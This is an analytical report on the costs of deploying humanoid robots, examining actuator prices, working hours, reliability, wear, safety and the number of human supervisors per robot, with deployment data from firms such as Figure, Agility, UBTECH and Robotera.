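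The possible saving is large enough to justify an expensive robot. A humanoid that needed no integration could cost $92,000 and still match the average arm on upfront cost. UBTECH already earns about that much per full-size humanoid, at $95,000 including services. The advantage grows if the factory changes its product, because much of the arm's fencing, tooling and programming then has to be replaced, whereas the humanoid only needs to learn a new task. (The arm would still win on a job that never changed, since it works faster and the IFR assumes it lasts 12 years.)

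Deployments so far suggest that humanoids need different integration work from conventional robots, but not much less of it. Robotera's logistics robots needed half a year of tuning, and nearly all of UBTECH's humanoid revenue comes from robots and services tailored to particular sectors. Customers who have to fence off their humanoids because safety standards are lacking also face a cost that the human shape was supposed to remove.

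However, software has a great advantage over fences and fixtures because a company can copy it. Suppose that teaching a humanoid a job takes four engineers half a year, at $150,000 a year each. This costs $300,000, or $30,000 per robot if the customer has ten. If the same software works for 1,000 robots at many sites, it costs $300 per robot. An arm's integrator can reuse designs too, but has to build the equipment again for every installation. The best test of the humanoid makers' argument would be how long a second and third site take to reach full speed, but makers have published very little about this.

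Handling unfamiliar objects may be the hardest part of a job to transfer. BCG's *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today* (2026) warns that demonstrations of coordinated movement by humanoids can signal rapid progress while dexterity remains limited. If a robot walks well but can't reliably grip a new package, someone still has to design a gripper or change the packaging.

The IFR reports that conventional robots are becoming easier to program and integrate, which is lowering deployment costs and attracting new kinds of customers. The same advances in vision and learning that help humanoids can also be used in an arm on a wheeled base. Humanoids therefore have to beat the integration costs of future arms, which will probably be lower than today's.

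### Inside an actuator

Humanoid robots won't become cheap unless their joints do, whatever happens to integration costs. William Blair attributes more than half of today's build cost to actuators and joints.

An actuator's motor turns quickly but with little force, while a joint has to move slowly and with more force, so a gear converts one into the other. A robot needs 49 newton-metres at the shoulders to hold out a 10-kilogram box. If a single joint carried that load through a 100-to-1 gear, its motor would need to supply about half a newton-metre, ignoring friction and the weight of the arm. With a 10-to-1 gear, it would need to supply about five. A motor's turning force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Getting ten times the force from the same motor would therefore produce a hundred times the heat, so the designer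 has to choose a larger motor with more copper and magnet material.

A harmonic gear achieves a high reduction ratio in a small space. It has a rigid ring with teeth on the inside and, within it, a thin steel cup with slightly fewer teeth on the outside. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which bends the cup so that its teeth meet the ring on two opposite sides. If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup 200, each turn of the motor moves the cup back by two teeth, or one hundredth of a turn. There is almost no play between the teeth. The cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor, and it needs good steel and accurate machining to do so without cracking.

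In a cycloidal gear, an off-centre shaft rolls a lobed disc around a ring of pins. Many lobes share the load, so the gear withstands shocks well, which is useful in a leg that hits the floor thousands of times a day. But it needs accurate machining to avoid play and vibration.

Some humanoids have linear actuators in the legs and arms, which push and pull in a straight line. These often contain a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers run between a central screw and a nut. The rollers touch the threads at many points, so a small screw can carry a heavy load. Manufacturers typically finish the threads by grinding, which is slow and requires costly machines.

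The remaining parts are the bearings, the encoder that measures the joint's angle, and the electronics that control the current. Roland Berger classes bearings and encoders as mature technology, which suggests their prices have less room to fall. It adds that nobody has yet shown how bearings wear under continuous walking.

### What the joints cost now

Suppliers of gears and screws usually negotiate prices by order, so the cost of a whole robot is often a better guide than the price of one part. The production cost of Unitree's four-legged robots is the closest thing to a dated cost record for legged-robot joints, because these robots consist largely of motors and gears and have no hands. That cost fell 39% over two years, or about 22% a year, partly because the mix of models changed. Roland Berger reports that the cost of motors and gears for humanoids is falling "drastically (up to 50%)",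 but gives no dates for that figure.

Chinese competition is one reason to expect further price cuts. Between 2012 and 2019, the average price of an industrial robot fell 38% in China, compared with 15% in North America. The IFR reports that Chinese makers have since become the largest suppliers in their home market, supplying 195,000 industrial robots in 2025, a 55% share. Many of their parts suppliers can also sell to humanoid makers.

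Roland Berger says actuator costs must fall by 50% to 90% but gives no starting price. The claim can still be tested using the cost estimates for whole robots. The next table assumes that actuators make up either about a third of parts cost, as in Roland Berger's 2035 forecast, or half, the low end of William Blair's estimate. The target is Roland Berger's 2035 cost for a full set of body actuators, using its figure for an entry-level robot for Unitree and its figure for an advanced robot for the others.

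| Robot | Parts cost | Actuators now | 2035 target | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, 2026 (William Blair) | $100,000 | $36,000–50,000 | $4,000 | 89–92% |
| Chinese, 2025 (Bank of America) | $35,000 | $12,700–17,500 | $4,000 | 69–77% |
| Unitree average, 2025 | $7,400–9,100 | $2,400–4,600 | $1,265 | 47–72% |

The range of 50% to 90% therefore agrees well with Roland Berger's price forecast. It is wide because today's makers differ so much: a Western company would need a 90% cut, and a company like Unitree perhaps half to two thirds. William Blair's share may also include the actuators in the hands, in which case the Western cut would be slightly smaller.

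For Chinese robots, though, "required" overstates the need for cheaper actuators. Cutting the actuators in Bank of America's robot from $17,500 to $4,000 would save $13,500, or $1.35 an hour over 10,000 hours. If the selling price fell in proportion, the buyer would save $2.45 to $3.65 an hour. That would be useful, but where labour costs $36 an hour it would rarely determine whether a robot is worth buying. The same calculation for the Western robot gives a saving of $8 to $12 an hour, which could well determine whether it is worth buying.

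### How fast actuators could become cheaper

The price of industrial arms fell by about half over 15 years, or by 78% after the generous quality adjustment, which is still short of 90%. Humanoid actuator prices could fall further because production will grow much faster. How much further depends on whether the actuators count as a new product or as additional units of an existing one.

The 7.6 million industrial robots sold so far contain at most about 46 million joints, assuming six each. If humanoid actuators benefit from all that experience, many of the early doublings of cumulative production, when costs fall fastest, have already happened. If their designs are too different for that experience to carry over, the count starts from the roughly 20,000 humanoids that makers had built by the end of 2025.

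If the industry follows the growth path to Roland Berger's baseline for 2035, makers will have built about 28 million humanoids by then. At 30 actuators each, those robots would contain 840 million actuators. Adding the joints in industrial robots, whose sales the IFR expects to reach 806,000 a year by 2029, brings the total to about 940 million.

| Starting point | Doublings by 2035 | Cost fall at 10% per doubling | Cost fall at 20% per doubling |
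|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid actuators as a new product | 10.5 | 67% | 90% |
| Humanoid actuators as more industrial robot joints | 4.4 | 37% | 62% |

A 50% cut by 2035 looks likely in three of the four cases. A 90% cut requires a fresh start on the learning curve, a learning rate as high as that of lithium-ion cells, and a market of 10 million humanoids a year. Western makers could get most of that cut sooner by buying at Chinese prices, but trade rules limit how far they can do so.

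The fresh start is plausible for the designs now in development. Roland Berger expects a move to cycloidal gears and to axial-flux motors, whose magnets and coils sit on facing discs and produce more turning force for their weight. Both technologies need one to three more years to mature. Roland Berger expects the first stable hardware designs around 2028 or 2029 and says that most of the smaller suppliers are still testing their parts and hesitate to invest in capacity. Large savings from standard, mass-produced actuators are therefore more likely after 2029 than before.

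The supply industry would also have to grow. The 600,000 or so industrial robots installed in 2025 needed at most 3.6 million joints. Making ten million humanoids a year would take 250 million to 350 million actuators, about 70 to 100 times as many. Roland Berger already reports long lead times for harmonic gears and high-torque motors. If demand grows faster than grinding capacity, prices could rise for a few years, as battery prices did in 2026.

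Humanoids might need less precise gears than industrial arms, which would ease the shortage. A playback arm returns to stored positions without visual feedback, so any play in the gears becomes an error at the tool. Play of one sixtieth of a degree at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by about 0.2 millimetres, and ten times as much play moves it by about 2 millimetres. A robot that tracks its hand with cameras can correct an error of that size as it reaches. Makers could use cheaper gears with looser tolerances, at least for jobs such as moving totes, though looser gears vibrate more and may wear faster.

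Magnets leave less room for savings. The strongest practical motors use neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and a joint that lifts a given weight needs a certain amount of magnet no matter how many robots the factory has built. William Blair lists these magnets among a humanoid's main cost inputs and warns investors that many key materials come from abroad. As manufacturing costs fall, the metal will make up a growing share of an actuator's price, as lithium now does in batteries. Makers can use weaker magnets without rare earths, but this makes the motors heavier, and every joint below them must carry the extra weight.

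## Working hours, wear and repair

Even if robot joints become cheaper, a buyer recovers the cost of a robot only while it is working. The forecasts with the longest schedules assume two to three times as many working hours as the best-documented deployments have provided.

The German consultancy Horváth assumes that a robot works over 5,800 hours a year, compared with about 1,700 for an employee, according to Outsourcing Today's *Horváth*. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the American company's robots loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Robotera's parcel-sorting robots in Shenzhen worked mainly from 7 p.m. to 2 a.m., according to Huxiu. The last two rows of the table extend these two schedules over a full year without holidays.

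| Forecast or site | Schedule | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dorr | 22 hours every day | 8,030 |
| Strategy& | Up to 20 hours on 350 days | 7,000 |
| Agility's cost model | 120 hours a week | 6,240 |
| Horváth | Round the clock, with short charging breaks | Over 5,800 |
| Two ordinary shifts | 16 hours on 250 days | 4,000 |
| Figure at BMW | 10 hours on weekdays | 2,600 |
| Robotera in Shenzhen | 7 hours every night | 2,555 |

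### How many hours a site has work

Huxiu reports that some of the Chinese parcel centres with Robotera robots work two shifts, and three at peak times. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of Agility's customers want one robot to cover three shifts. Two shifts are therefore a reasonable assumption for a busy site, but a robot can only work close to 6,000 hours a year if the site runs through most nights and weekends.

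Seasonal demand lowers a robot's average working hours. Suppose a warehouse runs two shifts all year and needs ten robots in its two busiest months but five the rest of the year. If it buys ten, each works about 2,330 hours a year instead of 4,000, and the hardware cost of a $90,000 robot with a five-year life rises from $4.50 to $7.70 an hour. With a third shift at the peak, the warehouse could manage with seven robots, each working about 3,330 hours a year, at $5.40 an hour.

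A robot can also be ready to work but have nothing to do. At a South Carolina factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, one of Agility's Digit robots loads an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean the parts, Ticong reports.

The BMW figures suggest how large such gaps can be. Figure's robots loaded just over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Each cycle covered three parts and was supposed to take 84 seconds, so the whole job should have taken about 700 hours. The other 550 hours must have gone on stoppages, slower cycles or waiting for the line, and Figure doesn't say how much went on each.

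### Charging and battery swaps

A robot with an eight-hour battery can work a single shift without stopping to charge, then charge overnight. On longer schedules, the share of time a robot can work is its running time divided by the sum of its running time and the time it spends charging or changing batteries.

All the figures in the next table come from the makers. Those for the new Digit 5 appear in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), those for Atlas in a Boston Dynamics data sheet (2026), and those for UBTECH's Walker S2 in a Robotics and Automation News article (2025). The Robot Report quotes Agility's chief executive as saying that the older Digit works two hours for each hour of charging.

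| Robot | Running time | Interruption | Share of time it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Digit | Up to 8 hours | Half as long as it ran | 67% |
| Digit 5 | 90 minutes | 9-minute charge | 91% |
| Walker S2 | 2 hours walking, 4 standing | Battery swap in under 3 minutes | 98–99% |
| Atlas | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Battery swap in 3 minutes | 98–99% |

For Digit 5, 91% of a day is almost 22 hours. Agility claims more than 20 working hours in 24, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If these specifications hold up in customers' buildings, charging will no longer prevent a 20-hour day.

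Atlas and Walker S2 change their own batteries, so the site has to buy spares. One spare per robot is enough for Atlas, because a battery takes an hour and a half to charge and lasts at least two hours. Roland Berger reports that the industry is aiming instead for 16 hours on one charge by 2028, without extra weight. That target is demanding because a robot drawing 500 watts would need 8 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a good figure for a lithium-ion pack, the battery would weigh 40 kilograms, while the robot in Roland Berger's study weighs 65 to 80 kilograms in total.

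Very fast charging requires a powerful charger and shortens a battery's life. To replace the energy used in 90 minutes of work in nine minutes, the charger has to supply ten times the robot's average power. A Digit 5 working 20 hours a day would charge about 13 times a day, or nearly 4,900 times a year. Replacing its batteries should still be a modest expense. If a $1,000 battery lasted 2,000 charges, it would provide 3,000 hours of work at 33 cents an hour.

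### What a stoppage costs

Engineers describe reliability with two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a machine operates, on average, before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of action, which in practice includes the wait for a technician or a part. Together they give availability:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a robot that moves 100 totes an hour stops once in every eight-hour shift. If each stoppage lasts half an hour, MTBF is 7.5 hours, MTTR is 0.5 hours and availability is 7.5 / 8, or about 94%. The table shows the effect of stoppage length. The last column uses the $90,000 robot that costs $12 per powered hour.

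| One stoppage per shift | Availability | Totes moved | Cost per productive hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, for a remote reset | 99% | 792 | $12.13 |
| 30 minutes, for help from someone on site | 94% | 750 | $12.80 |
| 2 hours, for a technician's visit | 75% | 600 | $16.00 |

Rare breakdowns can matter as much as daily ones. In the General Robots model, two repairs a year, each lasting a week, reduce availability to 96% even if nothing else goes wrong.

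The loss is larger when other work depends on the robot. If five robots each do one step of a process, with no stock of parts between them, one stoppage halts all five. If each robot is available 94% of the time and they stop independently, the line runs only about 73% of the time.

A site that can't tolerate this needs spare robots. Suppose a warehouse must have ten robots working, each is available 90% of the time, and they fail independently. With exactly ten, all are working only 35% of the time. With 11, at least ten are working 70% of the time, and it takes 13 to reach 97%. The warehouse therefore buys 30% more robots than the work requires. Raising availability from 90% to 98% would increase each robot's output by about 9% and also cut the number of spares needed from three to one.

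Industrial arms set a high standard for reliability. According to The Robot Report, robot problems stop a typical robot cell (the arm and the equipment around it) for about 2.5% of the available time, and the arm has broken in only a quarter of those cases. Robot problems make up just a fifth of all the cell's stoppages, which implies that the whole cell is down for about 12.5% of the time. Even a humanoid that never failed would therefore lose working hours when the conveyors and machines it serves stopped.

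AgiBot's G2 worked for 140 continuous hours on a consumer-electronics line with a 99.9% success rate, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. That is impressive for a new machine, but it is little evidence of how the robot would hold up over years of service. Even if the robot had no breakdowns during the run, and its failures came at random, the result would only show with 95% confidence that its mean time between failures was above 47 hours.

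### What wears out first

MTBF is easy to confuse with service life. If 100 robots each run for 650 hours and have ten breakdowns between them, their MTBF is 6,500 hours, or more than three years of single shifts. But service life can be measured only on robots that have been in use for a long time. These have each worked for only about four months, and every gearbox in the fleet could still wear out in its second year.

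On current evidence, hands are the least durable part of the robot. Roland Berger estimates that they last less than a year in volume use. A hand has many small joints and tendons, and it touches everything the robot handles.

Figure's account of its robots at BMW is the closest thing to a published failure record from a factory. Figure says the forearm was the top hardware failure point, because it had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a tight space and still get rid of heat. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals to the wrist motors through cables that flexed as the robot moved. Figure removed the board and those cables from its next model, Figure 03.

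Figure describes the hardware failures over the 1,250 hours as "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were. Six months of ten-hour weekdays come to about 1,300 hours, so the total is roughly the time needed to staff one workstation. That could mean very high availability. Huxiu cautions, however, that the hours are a total for the whole project, not for one robot, and Figure could have kept the station running by swapping out broken robots.

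Wear in the legs is slower and less certain. Figure's robots took about 1.2 million steps at BMW, or 960 an hour, in a job where they mostly moved between a rack and a welding fixture. At that rate, a robot would take 19 million steps in 20,000 hours. One that carried totes all day at one step a second would take 72 million. Each landing sends a shock through the ankle, knee and hip that an arm bolted to the floor isn't subject to, and the effect on the bearings over several years is still unknown.

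Small increases in load matter because, by the standard engineering formula, the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and can carry 22.7 kilograms, according to 凤凰网. A full load raises the weight on its legs by about 18%, which would shorten the life of the leg bearings by nearly 40% if the robot always walked fully loaded. Designers can fit larger bearings, but these add weight.

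Parts with a good record elsewhere may not last as long in a humanoid, according to P3's *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (2026). Sensors, drives and electronics from the car and automation industries let makers build prototypes quickly, but reach their limits in continuous operation. P3 attributes this to the change in operating conditions, not the quality of the parts.

### Three years or five

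If a robot lasts three years instead of five, its hardware cost per hour rises by two thirds. Replacing the hands every year over a five-year life would raise it by 51%. That figure counts four replacement sets, since the first comes with the robot, and assumes that hands make up the same share of the price as of parts cost, which is about 13% in Roland Berger's forecast for an advanced robot. The table assumes 2,000 hours a year and leaves out the technician's time.

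| Robot price | Five-year life | Three-year life | Five-year life, new hands every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $2.50 | $4.17 | $3.77 |
| $90,000 | $9.00 | $15.00 | $13.58 |
| $200,000 | $20.00 | $33.33 | $30.18 |

A year is also the longest hand life that Roland Berger found. If the $90,000 robot's hands lasted only six months, the hardware would cost about $19 an hour. Simple grippers would be much cheaper to maintain, so the last column is probably too high for moving totes.

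Some maintenance allowances look small beside these sums. Horváth assumes about €4,000 a year for an €80,000 robot, or 5% of the price, but a new set of dexterous hands every year would alone cost 13%. William Blair's analysts want to see 5% to 10%. Crowe reports that Agility plans to charge about $36,000 a year, or 18% of the price, for software and maintenance on a $200,000 robot, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that is for software.

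Service life is just as uncertain, because no humanoid model has been in commercial service for even five years. The IFR assumes a service life of 12 years for industrial arms. That figure is a statistical convention, but it is believable because factories have used these arms for half a century.

A robot may also become obsolete before it wears out. Figure retired its whole Figure 02 fleet when the next model arrived, after an 11-month deployment at BMW. Those were development machines, and Figure has not said what BMW paid. But if a customer had bought one for $90,000 and retired it after 1,250 hours, the hardware would have cost $72 an hour.

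An owner who expects a much better model in three years should use the current robot as heavily as possible, but wear limits the savings. Suppose the $90,000 robot becomes obsolete after five years or wears out after 20,000 hours, whichever comes first. Going from one shift to two halves its hardware cost from $9 to $4.50 an hour. Going from two shifts to Dorr's 22 hours a day does not reduce it further, because the robot then wears out in two and a half years.

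### Falls, safety and insurance

A fall can badly damage a walking robot. If the centre of mass of a 129-kilogram robot drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 1,000 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram box dropped from ten metres. The robot's hands, cameras and joints absorb much of that energy. If a $90,000 robot has one bad fall a year and the repair costs a tenth of its price, that adds $4.50 an hour on a single shift, not counting damage to goods or injury to people.

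Until now, operators have managed the danger mainly by keeping people away. Claims Journal reports that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. It quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers. Its sensors detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Claims Journal adds that legged robots are still less predictable around people than similar wheeled ones, and a bigger safety risk.

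A robot also loses working time when it shares the floor with people. Boston Dynamics says Atlas pauses when someone comes within a set distance and waits for them to pass. If someone walks by every five minutes and the robot waits 15 seconds each time, it loses 5% of its working time, and it could lose far more in a busy aisle.

Safety equipment has already increased from one robot generation to the next. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop, and the company later added an external safety system. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations with New ISO Safety* describes a safety controller that meets "performance level d", which in machine-safety standards means less than one dangerous failure of the safety function per million hours. That rating covers the circuit that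 commands a stop but not the robot's balance, so Agility has proposed a separate international standard for what it calls "dynamically stable" machines.

None of the hourly forecasts lists insurance as a separate cost. For the $90,000 robot on one shift, each 1% of the purchase price paid in yearly premiums would add 45 cents an hour, so insurance against damage to the robot should be affordable. Liability for injuries is harder to price. Roland Berger says it is unclear who is responsible when a robot's AI makes a physical error, and insurers have few accident records for estimating the risk.

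### How makers answer the reliability problem

Designs are improving quickly, and the hands of 2030 may not wear out as fast as those of 2026. Figure's forearm is one example of this progress. BMW has moved on to Figure 03 for a new job sorting parts into trolleys, according to The Robot Report, and Digit 5 has a new leg design for repetitive lifting. But a redesign also makes the old reliability record less useful. Agility's 65,000 operating hours come from earlier Digits with different legs and batteries, and the first Digit 5s were due to reach customers only in December 2026.

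Modular parts can raise availability by shortening repairs. Boston Dynamics says customers can replace Atlas's modules on site and train for certification to do their own repairs. If General Robots' two yearly repairs took an hour each instead of a week, availability would rise from 96% to 99.9%. The owner would still have to buy the replacement parts and keep some in stock.

Under robots-as-a-service, much of the repair risk moves to the maker, so an Agility customer doesn't lose $200,000 if a Digit lasts only three years. This also gives the maker a strong reason to build robots that last. Over time, however, the customers' fees have to cover the cost of repairs and early replacements. The customer also still bears the risk of having too little work for the robot, since a fixed monthly fee is the same for 100 hours of work as for 400. Unless the contract guarantees a minimum availability,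 the customer also pays for hours when the robot is out of service.

Buyers have little data for judging such a contract. Huxiu found no company that had published the price, working hours, downtime, human interventions and savings for a single real project. Figure's targets at BMW included zero interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine notes that the company did not share how well its robots met their targets. Agility, Figure and UBTECH have not published the mean time between failures, mean time to repair or number of falls for robots at customers' sites, or the age at which hands and joints needed replacing. Agility's 65,000 hours would be much more informative if the company also disclosed how many robots had shared them and how long the oldest had worked.

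## Human supervision and output per hour

A robot that is charged and in good repair can still get stuck or work more slowly than a person. Someone has to free a stuck robot, which adds to S, the cost of supervision. Slow work lowers q, the robot's acceptable output relative to a trained worker's. Most of the published forecasts leave S out and either set q at one or don't mention it.

### The people behind a robot

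On-site attendants assign jobs, pick up dropped goods and restart robots that have stopped. Remote helpers answer when a robot signals that it is stuck. Teleoperators directly control the robot's arms and hands from a distance. Engineers adapt the robot to new tasks, often with trainers who record demonstrations for its software to copy.

On-site work increases when robots change tasks. UBTECH's Walker S2 needs a person to switch its hands between tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTECH hoped to develop a single multifunctional hand during 2026.

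Training a humanoid robot takes a lot of labour. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Robot makers pay for most of this work as a development cost, but a customer with an unusual task may pay for it as part of installation.

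An hour of good training data cost about $118 in early 2026, according to William Blair's analysts. Suppose a new task needs 200 such hours, or $23,600, and the customer has ten robots that each work 10,000 hours over five years. Training for one task then adds 24 cents to the cost of each hour of work. If the robots move to a new task every three months, they need training for 20 tasks, which adds $4.72 an hour. The 200 hours are only illustrative, and a maker that already has a similar skill in its library would need fewer. But Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged in August 2026 that the company's robots need retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

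Makers of home robots openly rely on teleoperation. When 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could, with the owner's permission, remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do. If operators cost $20 an hour, 25 hours of this help a month would use up the $499 monthly fee.

Makers of factory humanoids say less. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Agility uses remote-controlled demonstrations to train Digit, but that is different from steering it during a shift. J.P. Morgan Private Bank warns that many headline-grabbing humanoid performances still depend on remote control or pre-programmed movements. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from makers and found that three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. Five didn't state whether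 it was, and none disclosed when a person was steering. Videos without this information can't be used to estimate S, though its absence doesn't prove that a person was steering.

### How many robots one helper can cover

The cost of remote help depends on one ratio:

supervision cost per robot hour = helper's hourly cost / robots per helper

The table uses hourly costs of $36, which an American warehouse pays for labour, and about $20, which General Robots assumed for a remote operator in a low-wage region ($50,000 a year for 2,496 hours). The last column divides by q for a robot that works at half a person's pace.

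| Robots per helper | Helper at $36 | Helper at $20 | Per human-equivalent hour, with a $36 helper and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36.00 | $20.00 | $72.00 |
| 5 | $7.20 | $4.00 | $14.40 |
| 10 | $3.60 | $2.00 | $7.20 |
| 50 | $0.72 | $0.40 | $1.44 |

With one American helper per robot, the customer pays for a person and a machine to do one job. Constant teleoperation could save money if the operator worked abroad for, say, $8 an hour. The $90,000 robot in Minevich's example costs $12 per powered hour, which would bring the total to $20. For the same amount of work, that is cheaper than a worker who costs $36 an hour if the robot works at more than 56% of the worker's pace. But this would send the work overseas, and its cost would follow foreign wages, not the price of robots.

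General Robots sees a turning point at about five robots per helper. Up to that number, people can watch the camera feeds and step in when they see trouble. Beyond it, the robot's software has to detect problems and request help. This is difficult because a robot that puts a tote on the wrong shelf without detecting the mistake won't send a request.

Once robots do call, the ratio depends on how often they call and how long each call takes:

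most robots one helper can cover = 1 / (calls per robot hour × hours per call)

If each robot needs help once per hour of work and each call takes three minutes (0.05 hours), one helper can support at most 20 robots. In practice, supporting that many would keep some robots waiting, because calls arrive at uneven intervals and more robots may stop while the helper is dealing with one.

The next table estimates the effect with the standard queueing formula for one repairer and a fixed group of machines. It assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length. The last column adds a $36 helper to the $12 robot and counts only the hours when the robot is working.

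| Robots per helper | Share of time the helper is busy | Share of time each robot works | Total cost per productive hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | $50.40 |
| 5 | 24% | 94% | $20.40 |
| 10 | 46% | 92% | $16.90 |
| 20 | 84% | 84% | $16.40 |
| 50 | 100% | 40% | $31.80 |

The cheapest arrangement is about 16 robots per helper, at $16.10 an hour. With 50 robots per helper, the helper's wage per robot is tiny, but on average 30 of the robots are standing still, so the site gets only as much work as it would from 20 robots running continuously.

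A ratio of 50 robots per helper makes sense only if the robots call for help much less often. At one three-minute call per eight-hour shift, they would work 99% of the time and cost about $12.80 an hour. A forecaster who assumes this ratio is therefore also assuming that the robots' software will rarely need help.

A large pool of helpers does better than the table suggests, because ten helpers are rarely all busy at once. Pooling helps less when one problem stops many robots at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars sent confirmation requests at once because traffic lights were dark, and the backlog left some cars stopped in the street. In a warehouse, a new type of packaging or a faulty software update could have the same effect.

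### Remote staff in robotaxi fleets

No humanoid maker has published how many robots each of its remote staff looks after. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reports that Waymo had expanded to 13 metropolitan areas by September but did not publish exact fleet sizes. The ratio may therefore have changed.

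Other fleets have used more people. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since loosened the rule. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one person watches 20 or more of the small robots that deliver food along pavements.

The 99.2% in that title is a share of the route, and a robot may spend a long time at a crossing that makes up only a few metres of it. Robots may therefore need help for more than 0.8% of their working time. At 0.8%, one person could in theory cover 125 robots, a much higher ratio, but staff also need spare time for calls that coincide.

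Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per assistant also needs adjusting before it is used to calculate an hourly cost, because it includes parked and charging cars. Waymo says its fleet drives over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 267,000 hours of driving. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so each assistant covers about 23 moving cars. At $36 an hour, the cost would be $1.57 per driving hour, compared with 84 cents if we divide by 43.

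Even the adjusted ratio may be too optimistic for humanoids. Waymo's remote assistants give advice when the car's software requests it, and the software can reject that advice. The company told the US Senate that its assistants have never driven its cars remotely on public roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Advice is often enough for a car, which can then continue driving by itself. But if a humanoid drops a box behind a conveyor, someone has to retrieve the box, either by controlling the robot's arms or in person.

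The ratio also leaves out people who do physical work on the cars, such as the depot workers described in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026). Their equivalent in a warehouse is the on-site attendant. Waymo's actual cost is probably lower than $1.57, because about half of its remote assistants are in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A humanoid maker could also hire remote assistants abroad, but its attendants would have to work on site.

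Nobody outside the companies can tell how busy the remote assistants are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Some of Waymo's 70 assistants may spend most of their shift waiting, in which case the same number could look after many more cars.

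Remote help is less urgent for warehouse robots than for driverless cars. A stopped car can block a street or endanger its passengers, so the company must respond within seconds, while a stopped robot in a fenced area can usually wait a few minutes. A remote helper's mistake also does less harm in a warehouse than on the road, where, according to the Senator's office, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

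A humanoid at a new site will probably need more help than a Waymo car, which performs one task that its maker has worked on for well over a decade. For the next few years, 5 to 20 robots per helper seems reasonable, at a cost of $1.80 to $7.20 per robot hour with American helpers. The 50 robots per helper in the General Robots model is possible later, but no published humanoid deployment supports it yet.

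### How much a humanoid does in an hour

Minevich reports JPMorgan's estimate of two humanoids per worker without specifying the robots or tasks. But the estimate agrees with what UBTECH, one of the largest makers, says about its own robot. Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to The Irish Times.

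Tam's range is probably not too low, because a company that sells robots has little reason to understate their speed. UBTECH's average of $95,000 per robot works out to $9.50 an hour over five years of single shifts. At the speeds in Tam's range, the hardware alone would cost $19 to $32 per human-equivalent hour.

UBTECH hopes to reach 80% by 2027. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the newspaper that 80% might be enough for factories because robots don't need breaks or holidays. Working longer would increase a robot's output per day but wouldn't change q.

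The best published result comes from Robotera's robots at a China Post parcel centre in Shenzhen. Huxiu gives their speed at four stages. The centre's skilled workers handle up to 1,200 parcels an hour, and its average worker just over 1,000. The last column is based on the earlier example of a robot that costs $15 per productive hour.

| Stage | Parcels an hour | Output relative to a skilled worker | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
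|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at the company's Beijing site | 600 | 0.50 | $30 |
| First results in Shenzhen, after a November 2025 start | 100 | 0.08 | $180 |
| March 2026 | 900 | 0.75 | $20 |
| End of May 2026 | 1,200 | 1.00 | $15 |

The fall from 600 to 100 shows that laboratory speed can be a poor guide to speed on the job. In Beijing, the lighting was steady and the parcels were fairly regular. The Shenzhen centre was dim and full of reflections at night, and its conveyors carried thousands of soft bags, boxes and oddly shaped parcels. Robots lost their connection or stopped, so the engineers worked the night shift beside them, then trained the models and adjusted the equipment during the day.

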